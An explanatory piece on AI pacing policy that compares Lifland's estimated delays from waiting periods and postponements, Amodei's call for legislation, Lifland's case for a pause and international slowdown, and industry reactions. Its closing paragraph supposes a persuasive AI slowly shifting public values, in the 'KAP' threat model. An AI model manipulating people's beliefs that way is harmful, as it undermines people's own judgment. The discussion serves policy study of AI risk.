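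In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time each measure would gain. For waiting periods, Lifland assumes that a company applies them throughout takeoff.

| Measure | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

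The six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Research continues during the postponement, so the training run will probably start with better algorithms than it would have six weeks earlier. A waiting period causes a longer delay because it slows research, and the lost time accumulates as each model helps to build the next. Based on these medians, the longer waiting period would add roughly one and a half to three months between SAR and TED-AI.

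Anthropic's own measures may not delay the first dangerous AI, because they don't bind its competitors. If a rival were only a month behind, Anthropic could lose a month without any benefit to the world. This is one reason Amodei wants legislation. He still opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He argues that it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely.

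Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, Lifland would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

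Others don't want even a modest slowdown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with Amodei's earlier call for companies to slow down together, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, the Indian Express reports.

A slowdown in research would lengthen KAP's interval without making existing AI less persuasive. Amodei's waiting period would restrict the use of new models in AI research, but it wouldn't by itself stop them from talking to the public. It would give a persuasive AI an extra 60 to 90 days. Lifland wants many years, which could be long enough for the slow change in public values that KAP describes.
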